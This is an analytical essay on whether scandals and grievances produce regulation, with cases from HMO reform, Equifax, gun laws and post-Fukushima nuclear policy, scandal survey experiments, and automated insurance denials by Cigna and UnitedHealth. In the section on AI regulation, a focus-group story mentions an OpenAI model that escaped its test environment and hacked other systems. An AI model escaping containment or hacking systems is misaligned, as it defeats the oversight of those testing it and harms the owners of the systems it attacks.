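Senators and the White House kept negotiating until the summer of 2002. They discussed a $1.5 million cap with an exception for "particularly serious" injuries but could not agree on which injuries qualified, according to KFF Health News' *107th Congress Failed To Pass Several Health-Related Bills*. The talks collapsed on 1 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiations Fail on Bill of Rights for HMO Patients* (2002) points to HMOs' heavy donations to Republicans and trial lawyers' close ties to Democrats.

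Bush had signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act two days earlier. Democrats hoped public anger at corporations would force Republicans to give way on HMOs too, but it did not. Far more Americans had a grievance against their insurer than had ever thought about auditors, yet the new regulator was for auditors. Congress eventually adopted several of the less disputed protections in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, but not the wider right to sue.

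### The insurers' retreat

Insurers had meanwhile started to give patients some of what they wanted. In November 1999, a month after the House passed its first bill, UnitedHealth, the country's second-largest health insurer with 14.5 million members, announced that it would let doctors make the final decision about treatment. Salon's *Letting docs decide* (1999) treated the move as a response to the threat of legislation. California Healthline's *UNITEDHEALTH* reports the company's simpler explanation, that it was spending $100 million a year on reviews and approving 99 per cent of requests.

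Low unemployment also pushed insurers to relax their restrictions. Employers cared more about keeping workers happy than about holding down premiums, the economist Robert Reischauer argues in KFF Health News' *Strong Economy Has Led to ‘Demise’ of Managed Care, NPR Reports*. Workers moved to looser plans, which paid part of the bill for doctors outside the network. By 2001 the most common of these covered 48 per cent of insured employees, about twice the HMOs' share. UnitedHealth's announcement may have mattered less than the headlines suggested. Heimoff (1999), in *What if They Threw a Revolution And No Health Plans Showed Up?*, found a muted reaction inside the industry.

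The retreat probably made it less risky for politicians to let the federal bill fail. The timing only partly supports the stronger claim that the retreat killed the bill by relieving the pressure, because both chambers passed bills in 2001, well over a year after UnitedHealth's announcement. By January 2002 the industry's trade association was citing its own polls to argue that voters now cared more about rising costs than about HMO reform. The association had an obvious interest in that finding, although the 1998 poll had already shown how much costs worried people.

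Whatever their motive, insurers had dropped a practice they were still free to resume. Prior authorization later spread again, and so did complaints about denials.

### The Equifax breach

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax, which sells lenders information about people's debts, disclosed that hackers had taken Social Security numbers and other data on more than 140 million Americans. The breach had victims in every congressional district and of every political persuasion, but it led to no federal privacy law. In 2018 Congress required credit bureaus to let people freeze their files for free, which makes it harder for thieves to borrow in their names. That was a minor provision of an act that mostly loosened banking rules, including parts of Dodd-Frank.

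The breach also came when no privacy bill had broad support. Culpepper told Grossmann that the Obama administration had tried to write one after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance, but its commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, insisted on consulting the technology companies first. After the companies had shaped the proposal, privacy advocates thought it worthless, and the companies preferred no law at all.

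Snowden's disclosures had a different effect in Europe, where the European Parliament was already considering a privacy law that lobbyists had been filling with exceptions. Culpepper says the public's anger gave legislators a reason to remove those exceptions, and the result was the General Data Protection Regulation. The European and American outcomes differ for other reasons too, including the fact that the US government was doing the spying. But the contrast suggests that a trigger has much more effect when legislators are already considering a bill.

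Equifax is a difficult case for Di Tella and Dubra's model of anger. Most of the people whose data it lost were not its customers and had no way to leave, which should have made them angrier. But they had never dealt with the company, paid it nothing directly, and could seldom trace a later fraud to this breach.

Reformers turned to the states instead, as they had with managed care. Twenty states now have privacy laws, but many are much weaker than California's. Culpepper says Amazon wrote Virginia's law and handed it to a legislator. Congress would now have to decide whether a federal law should override the state laws, which gives defenders of the strict ones a reason to block a mild federal law.

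### Mass shootings and gun laws

*The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compares what state legislatures did after a mass shooting with what they did in states and years without one. The study largely avoids selection bias because it starts from the shootings, not from the laws.

In the year after a shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills. Republican legislatures enacted more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while the study found no clear change in the laws that Democratic legislatures enacted. This would make sense if each party saw the shooting as proof of what it already believed, whether that too many people have guns or that too few of the victims had them.

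So a trigger reliably led to activity, but not always to stricter rules. A researcher who looked only for new restrictions would have missed the laws that loosened existing ones. Opponents of regulation can organise around a trigger just as reformers can. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. Poliquin still expects future shootings to help gun control advocates more, because those advocates are now better organised and have specific policies ready.

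Guns are an extreme case, since Americans had taken sides on them long before any particular shooting. Most complaints about companies start out less partisan but can become more so, as happened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud. But Culpepper and Lee found that left-leaning outlets blamed a lack of regulation, while right-leaning ones blamed Bankman-Fried's morals and stressed his donations to Democrats. Their audiences came away with different ideas of what, if anything, the government should do.

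Race can divide people in a similar way. Lee tells Simon in the interview *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* that pollution from petrochemical companies essentially killed a historically Black town near Lake Charles, Louisiana. He attributes other Louisianans' indifference to an "empathy wall".

### Germany and France after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Germany and France learned of the disaster immediately and neither suffered direct harm, so any difference in their responses must come mainly from the countries themselves.

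Within days of the Fukushima disaster, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government reversed its decision of the previous year to let Germany's reactors run for longer. The Greens then won a state election in a conservative region. Three months later, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*. Germany's law was abrupt and sweeping, but France kept its reactors.

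Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, in a movement that led to the founding of the Green Party, as the columnist Andreas Kluth notes. The French protested too, but their protests never produced a party of comparable strength. The theory of accumulated grievance predicts this contrast, but the two countries also differed in at least three other ways.

**Dependence.** France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany's share peaked at roughly 25 per cent, according to *The Nuclear Option* (Blecking, 2024). Closing the reactors would have been far harder for France. That difference surely mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Britain relied on nuclear power less than Germany did, yet its government kept supporting new reactors after a safety review.

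The German state election came about two weeks after the disaster, so Merkel's party saw almost immediately that defending nuclear power might lose it votes. Proportional representation had also given the Greens seats in parliament since the 1980s, whereas French voting rules make it harder for a small party to win seats.

A government of Social Democrats and Greens had already negotiated a nuclear phase-out in 2000 and 2001. Merkel's extension of reactor lifetimes had been in place for only a few months when the tsunami struck. The energy writer Craig Morris describes her decision as a return to a plan that Germany had only briefly abandoned.

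Germany's earlier plan to phase out nuclear power is the strongest evidence against the idea that Fukushima released decades of stored anger. Germany had already responded to the grievance once, without a disaster that year forcing it to act, and in 2011 it mainly restored the phase-out it had just rolled back. The Do Not Call law of 2003 was similarly quick because it preserved a remedy that people already had.

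Even so, the grievance contributed to the outcome. Without the protests, the Green Party would probably not have been in government in 2000, and Merkel would have had no plan to return to. The German case is better evidence that a long grievance can leave behind a party, a law and experienced campaigners than that anger itself accumulates.

### Conditions that recur in failures

Five conditions recur in cases where a grievance brought no sweeping rules, but each also appears in at least one case where a law passed.

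| Condition | Where it went with failure | Where a law passed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan division | Gun restrictions; the right to sue HMOs | Dodd-Frank, with three Republican votes in the Senate |
| Voluntary concessions | UnitedHealth's retreat from prior authorization | Vehicle safety in 1966, after car makers had begun to fit front seat belts as standard |
| Easy exit | Workers' move from HMOs to looser plans | Meat inspection in 1906, although customers could stop buying meat and many did |
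| Missing jurisdiction | States' lack of power over self-insured plans | The 1906 food law; the Do Not Call law |
| No ready text | Federal privacy law after Equifax | Meat inspection; Sarbanes-Oxley, if Enron was the trigger |

The evidence is strongest for partisan division, because the study of mass shootings covers many events, while the evidence for each of the other conditions comes from one or two cases. Parties can divide over a response even when their voters share the grievance. In 1998 Republican and Democratic voters wanted the same protections from HMOs in almost equal numbers, but their representatives could not agree on how patients should enforce them.

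A lack of jurisdiction can help reformers as well as hinder them, because it gives them an argument for a federal law, as it did in 1906. But ERISA was hard to change because large employers joined the insurers in defending it. The law spared those employers from following different rules in every state.

Losing customers can give an industry a reason to support regulation, but it doesn't always. When meat sales fell, the packers themselves had a reason to want a government stamp on their products. Workers who left an HMO for a less restrictive plan put no such pressure on the industry, because the same insurer often sold both.

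## Experiments on whether corporate scandals raise support for regulation

Survey experiments can test, on a small scale, how a scandal changes people's views, which is hard to learn from history because no one can observe 1906 without *The Jungle* or 2010 without the Goldman Sachs emails. Researchers randomly assign some people to read a news article about a scandal and others to read a dull article about a company, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers must come from what they read. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee have run such experiments with various colleagues on banks, Facebook, oil and cryptocurrency.

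### Bank scandals in six countries

Culpepper and colleagues ran the *Banklash* experiments in 2020 in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The headline total of 27,673 is the number of people who filled in a background questionnaire, of whom 17,474 returned between February and May for the main experiment.

The scandal articles used language from real press coverage of one bank in each country, such as Wells Fargo in the United States. The control article described the ordinary business of a familiar company that was not a bank, such as Office Depot. Readers then responded to six statements, including one that bank executives should face jail if they take excessive risks that endanger jobs and the economy. Culpepper and colleagues combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating more support for stricter regulation.

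| Article | Effect on support for regulation, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Plain account of the scandal | 0.10 |
| Scandal with comments from a left-wing party | 0.10 |
| Scandal with comments from a right-wing party | 0.13 |
| Scandal with an account of the bank's hold over its regulators | 0.12 |
| Scandal told through one victim | 0.11 |
| Favourable article about the bank and its chief executive | Not significant |

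The five scandal effects range from 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Lee told Grossmann that he had expected the victim's story to have a much larger effect, partly because of his own years as a political organiser. FDA officials evidently expected the same after the Elixir deaths. A sympathetic victim may still help to get a scandal into the newspapers, but an experiment that gives everyone the article cannot measure that.

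When each country was analysed separately, the effects were significant in Australia, France, Germany and the United States but not in Britain or Switzerland. The British and Swiss results pointed the same way and did not differ significantly from the others, so they don't establish that people there react differently.

Between August and October 2020, Culpepper and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different scandal at a different bank in each country. They used only the article about the bank's influence over its regulators, which had the most consistent effect in the spring.

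| Country | All scandal articles, February to May | Regulator article, August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Significant | 0.09 |
| France | Significant | 0.10 |
| Britain | Not significant | 0.10 |
| Germany | Significant | Not significant |
| United States | Significant | Not significant |
| Switzerland | Not significant | Not significant |
| All six together | Significant | 0.06 |

The pooled effect replicated, but at half the size that the same type of article produced in the spring. Culpepper and colleagues report matching results in four of the six countries, including Switzerland, where neither round found an effect. They attribute the mismatch in the United States to the heated election campaign of September 2020 and the one in Germany to details of the article. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. Chance may also have played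 a part, because the type of article that looks most reliable in one round has usually benefited from some luck and tends to do worse in the next.

### Facebook in four countries

In March 2023 Culpepper and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 3,986 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Participants answered background questions and, about ten days later, read either a control article or one about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, by then five years old. The regulation scale again ran from 1 to 5 and averaged responses to four statements, including one that stricter rules are worth having even if they lead to fewer inventions like the iPhone.

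Support for regulation rose in all four countries, by 0.32 in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Culpepper and colleagues had expected no effect on Americans, because the large technology companies are based there. The reactions of people on the left and right did not differ significantly in any country.

The experiment also measured salience, which, according to the friction model, a scandal should change more than opinion. Salience rose by 0.44 points overall and by 0.55 in France and the United States. The article changed both opinion and salience, though it seems to have changed salience more. The comparison is rough because one measure is a single question and the other is an average of four.

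Readers of the scandal article also said they were more likely to protest, sign a petition, contact a representative or look for more information. The increase was significant overall and in Germany and the United States, but not in Britain or France. These are intentions, which are easier to state in a survey than to carry out.

Culpepper and colleagues also found that the readers who came to see the issue as more important had been especially unlikely to take political action beforehand and trusted government less than other readers. They see this as a sign that scandals engage people who normally ignore politics. The evidence is weak because it comes only from people who read the scandal article. Someone who felt indifferent when taking the first survey would probably have given low ratings for both the issue's importance and their likelihood of taking action, then higher ratings for both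 in the next survey, whatever the article said.

### Does anger do the work?

The scandal article's largest effect was on anger, which rose by 1.58 points. Culpepper and colleagues then used *mediation analysis*, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

1. They estimated how much the article raised anger (1.58).
2. They estimated how much more regulation people wanted for each extra point of anger, comparing people who had read the same article (0.144).
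3. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that runs through anger, about 0.23 points.

They conclude that anger accounts for more than 99 per cent of the article's effects on support for regulation, salience and willingness to act. The figure for salience is puzzling, because its coefficient in the second step is 0.194, which puts the effect through anger at about 0.31 points, only 70 per cent of the 0.44-point rise. Differences between the statistical models may explain the gap.

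A more basic problem is that the experiment randomly assigned who read the article but not who got angry. The second step compares angrier readers with calmer ones, who differ in other ways too. The article also reported that Facebook had escaped legal liability. This might have both angered readers and convinced them that the law was too weak, and that conviction, rather than the anger, could have raised support for new rules. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that the detail about liability may have influenced readers separately from the scandal. To isolate anger, an experiment would have to vary how angry people felt while giving them all the same facts.

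Their data also allow a direct test of whether a scandal releases stored anger. Before the experiment, they asked participants how angry they were at big technology firms. The article raised support for regulation by 0.316 points among people with little anger, but by only 0.125 among those with a lot. People who already thought the economy was rigged also moved less than others. The pressure metaphor implies the opposite. This may be partly because angry people already wanted strict rules and had less room to move up a five-point scale. Still, the scandal mainly raised support among people who had not been angry before.

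Comparisons between countries show the opposite pattern. The Swiss trusted big banks more than people in the other five countries did, and Switzerland was the only country where neither round of bank articles changed people's views. Culpepper and colleagues suggest that Switzerland had less latent opinion for a scandal to activate. That may be true, but the explanation rests on one country's results, whereas the Facebook comparison draws on thousands of individuals. Both findings could hold if a scandal changes opinion only where there is already some general distrust, and then has the most effect on people who did not yet share it.

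### Could so small a shift produce a law?

Suppose support for regulation follows a normal distribution and a scandal raises everyone's support by 0.15 standard deviations, about the average effect of the first bank articles. If half the public favoured regulation before the scandal, about 56 per cent will favour it afterwards. The increase is smaller if opinion was lopsided to begin with.

| Support before | Support after a shift of 0.15 standard deviations |
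|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 75% |

A shift of this size can produce a majority for regulation when the public is evenly divided, but not when only a small minority supports it. It adds little where most people already want stricter rules, as is usual with an old grievance.

Culpepper and colleagues present a more dramatic figure from the Facebook experiment. Among readers of the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent for centrists and conservatives, and from 53 to 63 per cent for progressives. They write that the coverage created a cross-party majority. But these figures compare the same readers before and after, and the main text gives no matching figures for the control group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice or from other news in between.

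The cut-off also exaggerates the change. "Strong" support means an average above 4, so a person who answered "agree" to all four statements scored exactly 4 and did not count. Changing one answer to "strongly agree" made that person a strong supporter. The randomised comparison shows that the article raised average support, but supporting the claim about a new majority requires the control group's figures.

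A scandal could influence politicians more by raising an issue's salience than by changing opinions. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour a rule, but only 5 per cent of those supporters, or 3 per cent of the electorate, would base their vote on it. If a scandal shifts opinion by 0.15 standard deviations, support rises to about 66 per cent and this group grows to 3.3 per cent of the electorate. If instead nobody changes sides but the share of supporters who would vote on the issue rises to 15 per cent, the group triples to 9 per cent. These proportions are invented, and opponents of the rule may start to care more too, but the example shows why a politician might respond to a scandal that barely changes polls about policy.

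Lee argues in the interview with Grossmann that a scandal creates common knowledge, meaning that people learn of the wrongdoing and know that everyone else has too. Someone reading an article alone in an online survey doesn't learn that others know, so the experiments may miss much of a real scandal's effect. They also leave out politicians, who act on what they expect voters to do. The claim that legislators give way because they fear an angry public therefore still rests on case histories, such as the disputed week before the Senate took up Dodd-Frank.

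### Outside the experiment

Participants in these experiments read the researchers' material once, with no reply from the company. A real scandal may stay in the news for weeks, which would probably strengthen its effect. But many people never read about it, and others hear a version that suits their politics.

*Media effects revisited*, by Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, combined an experiment on 968 Americans with surveys of people who had followed news of the FTX collapse for themselves. In the experiment, reading an article about the scandal raised support for cryptocurrency regulation by 0.23 points among Republicans but did not change support among Democrats. In the surveys, Democrats who had heard of the collapse wanted more regulation, but Republicans who had heard of it did not. The likely reason is that the assigned article blamed weak regulation as well as FTX's founder. Republicans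 were evidently open to that argument, but their usual news sources seldom made it.

The results for climate change were less consistent. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty in public. Culpepper told Grossmann that British, French and German participants who read about this wanted more climate regulation and cared more about the issue. In the United States, Democrats wanted more regulation but Republicans did not, and neither group cared more about the issue. Banks and technology are what political scientists call "hard" issues, on which few people have firm views, whereas Americans already know what their party thinks about the climate. According to Prospect, Culpepper and Lee found that Americans stand out on climate for how certain they are that they understand it.

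It is also unclear how long the effects last. Culpepper and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly about banks partly to find this out, but *Banklash* does not report it. The Facebook experiment had no later survey. The best hint comes from the FTX surveys, which still showed the partisan pattern about four months after the bankruptcy, although people had seen months of further coverage by then. Even the quick laws of 1906 and 1938 took months to pass, so an effect that disappeared within days would help reformers only if coverage continued.

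### Stories about harm from AI

Culpepper expects AI to follow the pattern. He told Grossmann that voters on the left and right already want AI regulated while politicians hold back, and that when a scandal comes, "you can bet you're going to get big AI regulation". He thinks a financial crash or a failure of AI in defence is at least as likely as job losses to trigger regulation. The Facebook results make it plausible that a scandal would raise support for regulating AI, since AI is also a technical subject on which many people have no settled view. But a scandal involving a company closely tied to one political party could divide people, as FTX did.

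Experiments on AI have only partly tested the prediction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined a common worry among critics of AI safety campaigns that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present problems. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities. Participants remained highly concerned about current harms even after reading dramatic warnings about the future. This suggests that campaigners can raise both subjects, but people who are concerned about a harm may not support a law to address it.

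In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise more concern than extinction does. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, so they have a practical interest in finding effective messages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does measure support for regulation, by asking people to choose between paired proposals that differ in their purpose, in whether governments or technology firms draw them up, and in whether they apply nationally or internationally. This design can show which rules people prefer, but not whether a scandal makes them want more regulation.

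The closest match in content is a set of focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story in three stages: familiar complaints about jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally possible catastrophes. Engagious reports that this worked with both sexes and both ideologies. If so, everyday grievances could help build support for rules against severe risks. But focus groups have no randomly assigned control group, so they cannot show how much support the story added, or whether people would have reacted as favourably to the complaints about jobs and children alone.

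## Automated health insurance denials

American insurers cut back on prior authorization in the late 1990s but later returned to it, and they now use software to help decide what to pay for. In 2023 journalists reported that Cigna and UnitedHealth were using it to refuse payment on a large scale. Patients had complained about refusals long before that, so it is hard to tell how much of their anger is about software rather than insurers.

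### How an insurer decides what to pay for

An insurer can refuse to pay at three points:

- before treatment, when a doctor asks for prior authorization;
- during a stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility, when the insurer reviews whether the patient still needs to be there;
- after treatment, when the doctor or hospital sends in a claim.

Staff or software first compare the request with the insurer's coverage rules. They approve clear cases and usually send doubtful ones to a nurse and then to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Most of the controversy is about whether the doctors who sign the refusals really make the decision.

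Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for a given test or procedure. If the claim's diagnosis is not on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a medical director signs the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum. PxDx is more than a decade old and makes no predictions. In its reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it hardly counts as AI.

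nH Predict is a statistical tool. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older Americans. It uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will need and where they will go next. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a planning aid. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They also use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay should continue. So even on the company's own account, a prediction can influence when a patient's coverage comes up for review, though not the result.

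Newer models can compare a patient's records with a coverage policy. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a system called "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" after hearing that it saved six to ten minutes per review, with a doctor or nurse still checking the evidence. Large language models can also summarise a file and draft a decision. Much less public evidence exists about these models than about PxDx or nH Predict, and none of the main lawsuits concerns them.

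### From a blood test to an outside review

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with insurance through his employer, took a refusal through every stage of Cigna's process, as ProPublica describes:

1. In the autumn of 2021 he had a $350 blood test for persistent bone pain. It confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency.
2. Early in 2022 Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter refused about 60,000 claims in a single month that year.
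3. In April another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a test is how a doctor would find one.
4. In late June an independent doctor reviewed the file and found the test necessary. Cigna paid.

Van Terheyden had at least had his test, but a patient who needs prior authorization may have to wait for care. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer first reconsiders its own decision. If it refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by Medicare. The patient can then appeal three more times, the last time to a federal judge.

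Few patients start this process. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives figures for all of Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises federal inspectors' findings on three kinds of post-hospital care at 19 insurers. The table shows what happens to 1,000 requests at each set of rates.

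| Type of care | Refused at first | Appealed | Reversed by the insurer | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 77 | 9 | 7 | 70 |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 120 | 22 | 21 | 99 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 540 | 167 | 72 | 468 |
| Long-term acute care hospital, June 2024 | 650 | 234 | 84 | 566 |

The nursing facility figures are the most damaging for insurers, which reversed 95 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed. That rate may overstate how many refusals were wrong overall, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If every unchallenged refusal was correct, only about 17 per cent of all refusals were wrong. Some reversals may also have nothing to do with the merits. KFF points out that a doctor may have left out a document the first time, and that an insurer may give in because losing before the independent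 reviewer lowers its official quality rating.

Even so, the refusals did harm. According to KFF, they delayed care by an average of five or six days for people who had just left hospital or were waiting to leave.

### What the evidence shows about software

The evidence that software caused refusals is strongest for Cigna's PxDx. Refusing a claim after a normal review can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small bills without looking at them. PxDx made refusals cheap, and in two months of 2022 Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 payments, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to PxDx in 2014, the company estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid.

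ProPublica's reporting does not show how many of those refusals were wrong. Appeals cannot settle the question either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work on PxDx, says it simply found claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system speeds up payment and that nobody loses care, since patients have already had the treatment. A refusal does not take away that treatment, but an unexpected $350 bill may make a patient hesitate to have the next test.

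The main evidence on nH Predict comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused care after a hospital stay about three times as often as other care, and Humana did so more than sixteen times as often. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this care rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process and handing more of the work to naviHealth.

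Insurers could suspend prior authorization in 2020 because of the pandemic, which may explain part of the rise since then but cannot explain why UnitedHealthcare refused nursing facility requests nine times as often in 2022 as in 2019, before the pandemic. However, naviHealth brought new staff, procedures and targets as well as an algorithm, and the report does not separate their effects. It calls the data troubling "regardless of whether" software or human discretion was responsible.

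Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which the company stressed the cost of these hospitals to its reviewers. The report emphasises this training rather than software, but software may also have contributed. Humana had used naviHealth as a contractor since 2017, and the subcommittee could not establish how far Humana used automation to refuse requests.

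The closest to direct evidence is a test that UnitedHealthcare ran in early 2021. According to the minutes of an internal committee meeting, an "auto authorization" model made reviews faster and increased refusals. The company said refusals rose because the model found evidence against approval that reviewers had missed. If so, the extra refusals may have been correct, but the minutes do not show whether anyone checked. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

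A later report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that naviHealth refused 14 per cent of nursing facility requests in June 2024. Insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11 per cent, and other contractors refused 9 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

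These figures are probably not evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealth says its care coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the period covered by the inspectors' data, and that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. Yet naviHealth refused 68 and 73 per cent of those requests, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, a report by the trade publication Becker's. If UnitedHealth is right, naviHealth did not use the tool for the excessive refusals that the inspectors found.

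The inspectors' figures cover only admissions, but the main allegation against nH Predict is that it leads naviHealth to cut off stays that have already begun. In July 2026, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how often it ends coverage of nursing stays and how often patients win their appeals. Until someone publishes those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how often, if at all, the predictions have led to wrongful refusals.

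In a 2023 American Medical Association survey, cited in the subcommittee's 2024 report, 78 per cent of doctors said that prior authorization sometimes led patients to abandon treatment, and 24 per cent said that it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. According to the senators' letter, most providers in the association's latest survey believe predictive software has increased refusals or will do so. Doctors cannot see the software behind the refusals, and prior authorization takes up their time and costs them money, so their reports of harm to patients are more useful than their views on its cause.

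### The lawsuits

Patients have sued all three insurers, but none of the cases is close to a verdict. The lawsuits may reveal less about the software than people expect, because most of the surviving claims are about who made the decisions, not whether the decisions were medically right.

In the case against Cigna, filed in July 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let some patients argue that Cigna broke its duty to them by promising a doctor's review and using PxDx instead. But the judge found that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. Those patients had not received the letter Cigna sends with each PxDx denial, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. People who suspect that a computer denied their claims may therefore be wrong.

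By August 2026, only two named patients remained in the case. That month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

Patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law pre-empts them, but left the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left open whether the nH Predict tool makes those decisions, which the company denies. It required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and what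 incentives naviHealth gave its staff, but not the source code. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue as a class, and schedules the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

Humana's patients accuse it of using nH Predict without telling them. MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025) reports that a judge let their claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract continue. In May 2026, the patients told the court they needed more time before asking to sue as a class, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

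Internal emails could still become public through these cases, as Goldman Sachs's did before the Dodd-Frank vote. Written instructions to staff to follow the prediction regardless of the patient's condition would be damaging in a way that refusal rates are not. The court filings made public so far contain no such instructions.

### The killing of Brian Thompson

On 4 December 2024 a gunman shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in New York. Police found words on the ammunition that echoed a common criticism of how insurers avoid paying claims.

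Many people responded online by describing treatment that insurers had refused to cover. Some mocked the victim or praised the suspect. Such posts are a poor guide to public opinion because they come from people who choose to write them. A poll by NORC at the University of Chicago later that month found that most Americans held the killer responsible, and that most also thought insurers' refusals had contributed to the killing.

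Later polls show that the grievance is widespread. KFF reports that about two thirds of people on Medicare call insurers' delays and denials a major problem, and about seven in ten insured adults find prior authorization a burden. The questions were about insurers, not software, and because the polls were taken after the killing, they cannot show what effect it had.

No law can be confidently traced to the killing. California enacted the best-known law on insurers' use of AI before it happened. Several states passed similar laws in the first half of 2025, and the killing may have contributed, but the news reports and lawsuits of 2023 had already given legislators a reason to act. In Congress, members of both parties have introduced bills on prior authorization, which KFF listed as still pending in January 2026.

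In the clearest response, large insurers promised the government in June 2025 that they would simplify prior authorization. The pledge was voluntary, like UnitedHealth's retreat in 1999. Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare agency, referred to violence over the issue when he announced the pledge. KFF says insurers publish too little data for anyone to judge whether the pledge has changed much.

### What the new rules require

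In April 2023 the Medicare agency issued a federal rule on Medicare Advantage, applying to coverage from 2024, that mainly concerns the grounds for refusing care. Insurers may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or check that care is medically necessary. They must follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare and can use their own only where Medicare's are incomplete. In February 2024 the agency added that an insurer may use an algorithm to help with decisions but cannot end a patient's stay based only on a prediction of how long it will last.

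The rule does not appear to have reduced refusals. The refusal rate across Medicare Advantage rose from 6.4 per cent in 2023 to 7.7 per cent in 2024. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6 per cent of nursing facility requests in 2022 and 12.9 per cent in June 2024. That difference of 0.3 points, between a full year and a single month, is closer to no change, though Blumenthal and Hawley suggest that the problem has, if anything, become worse.

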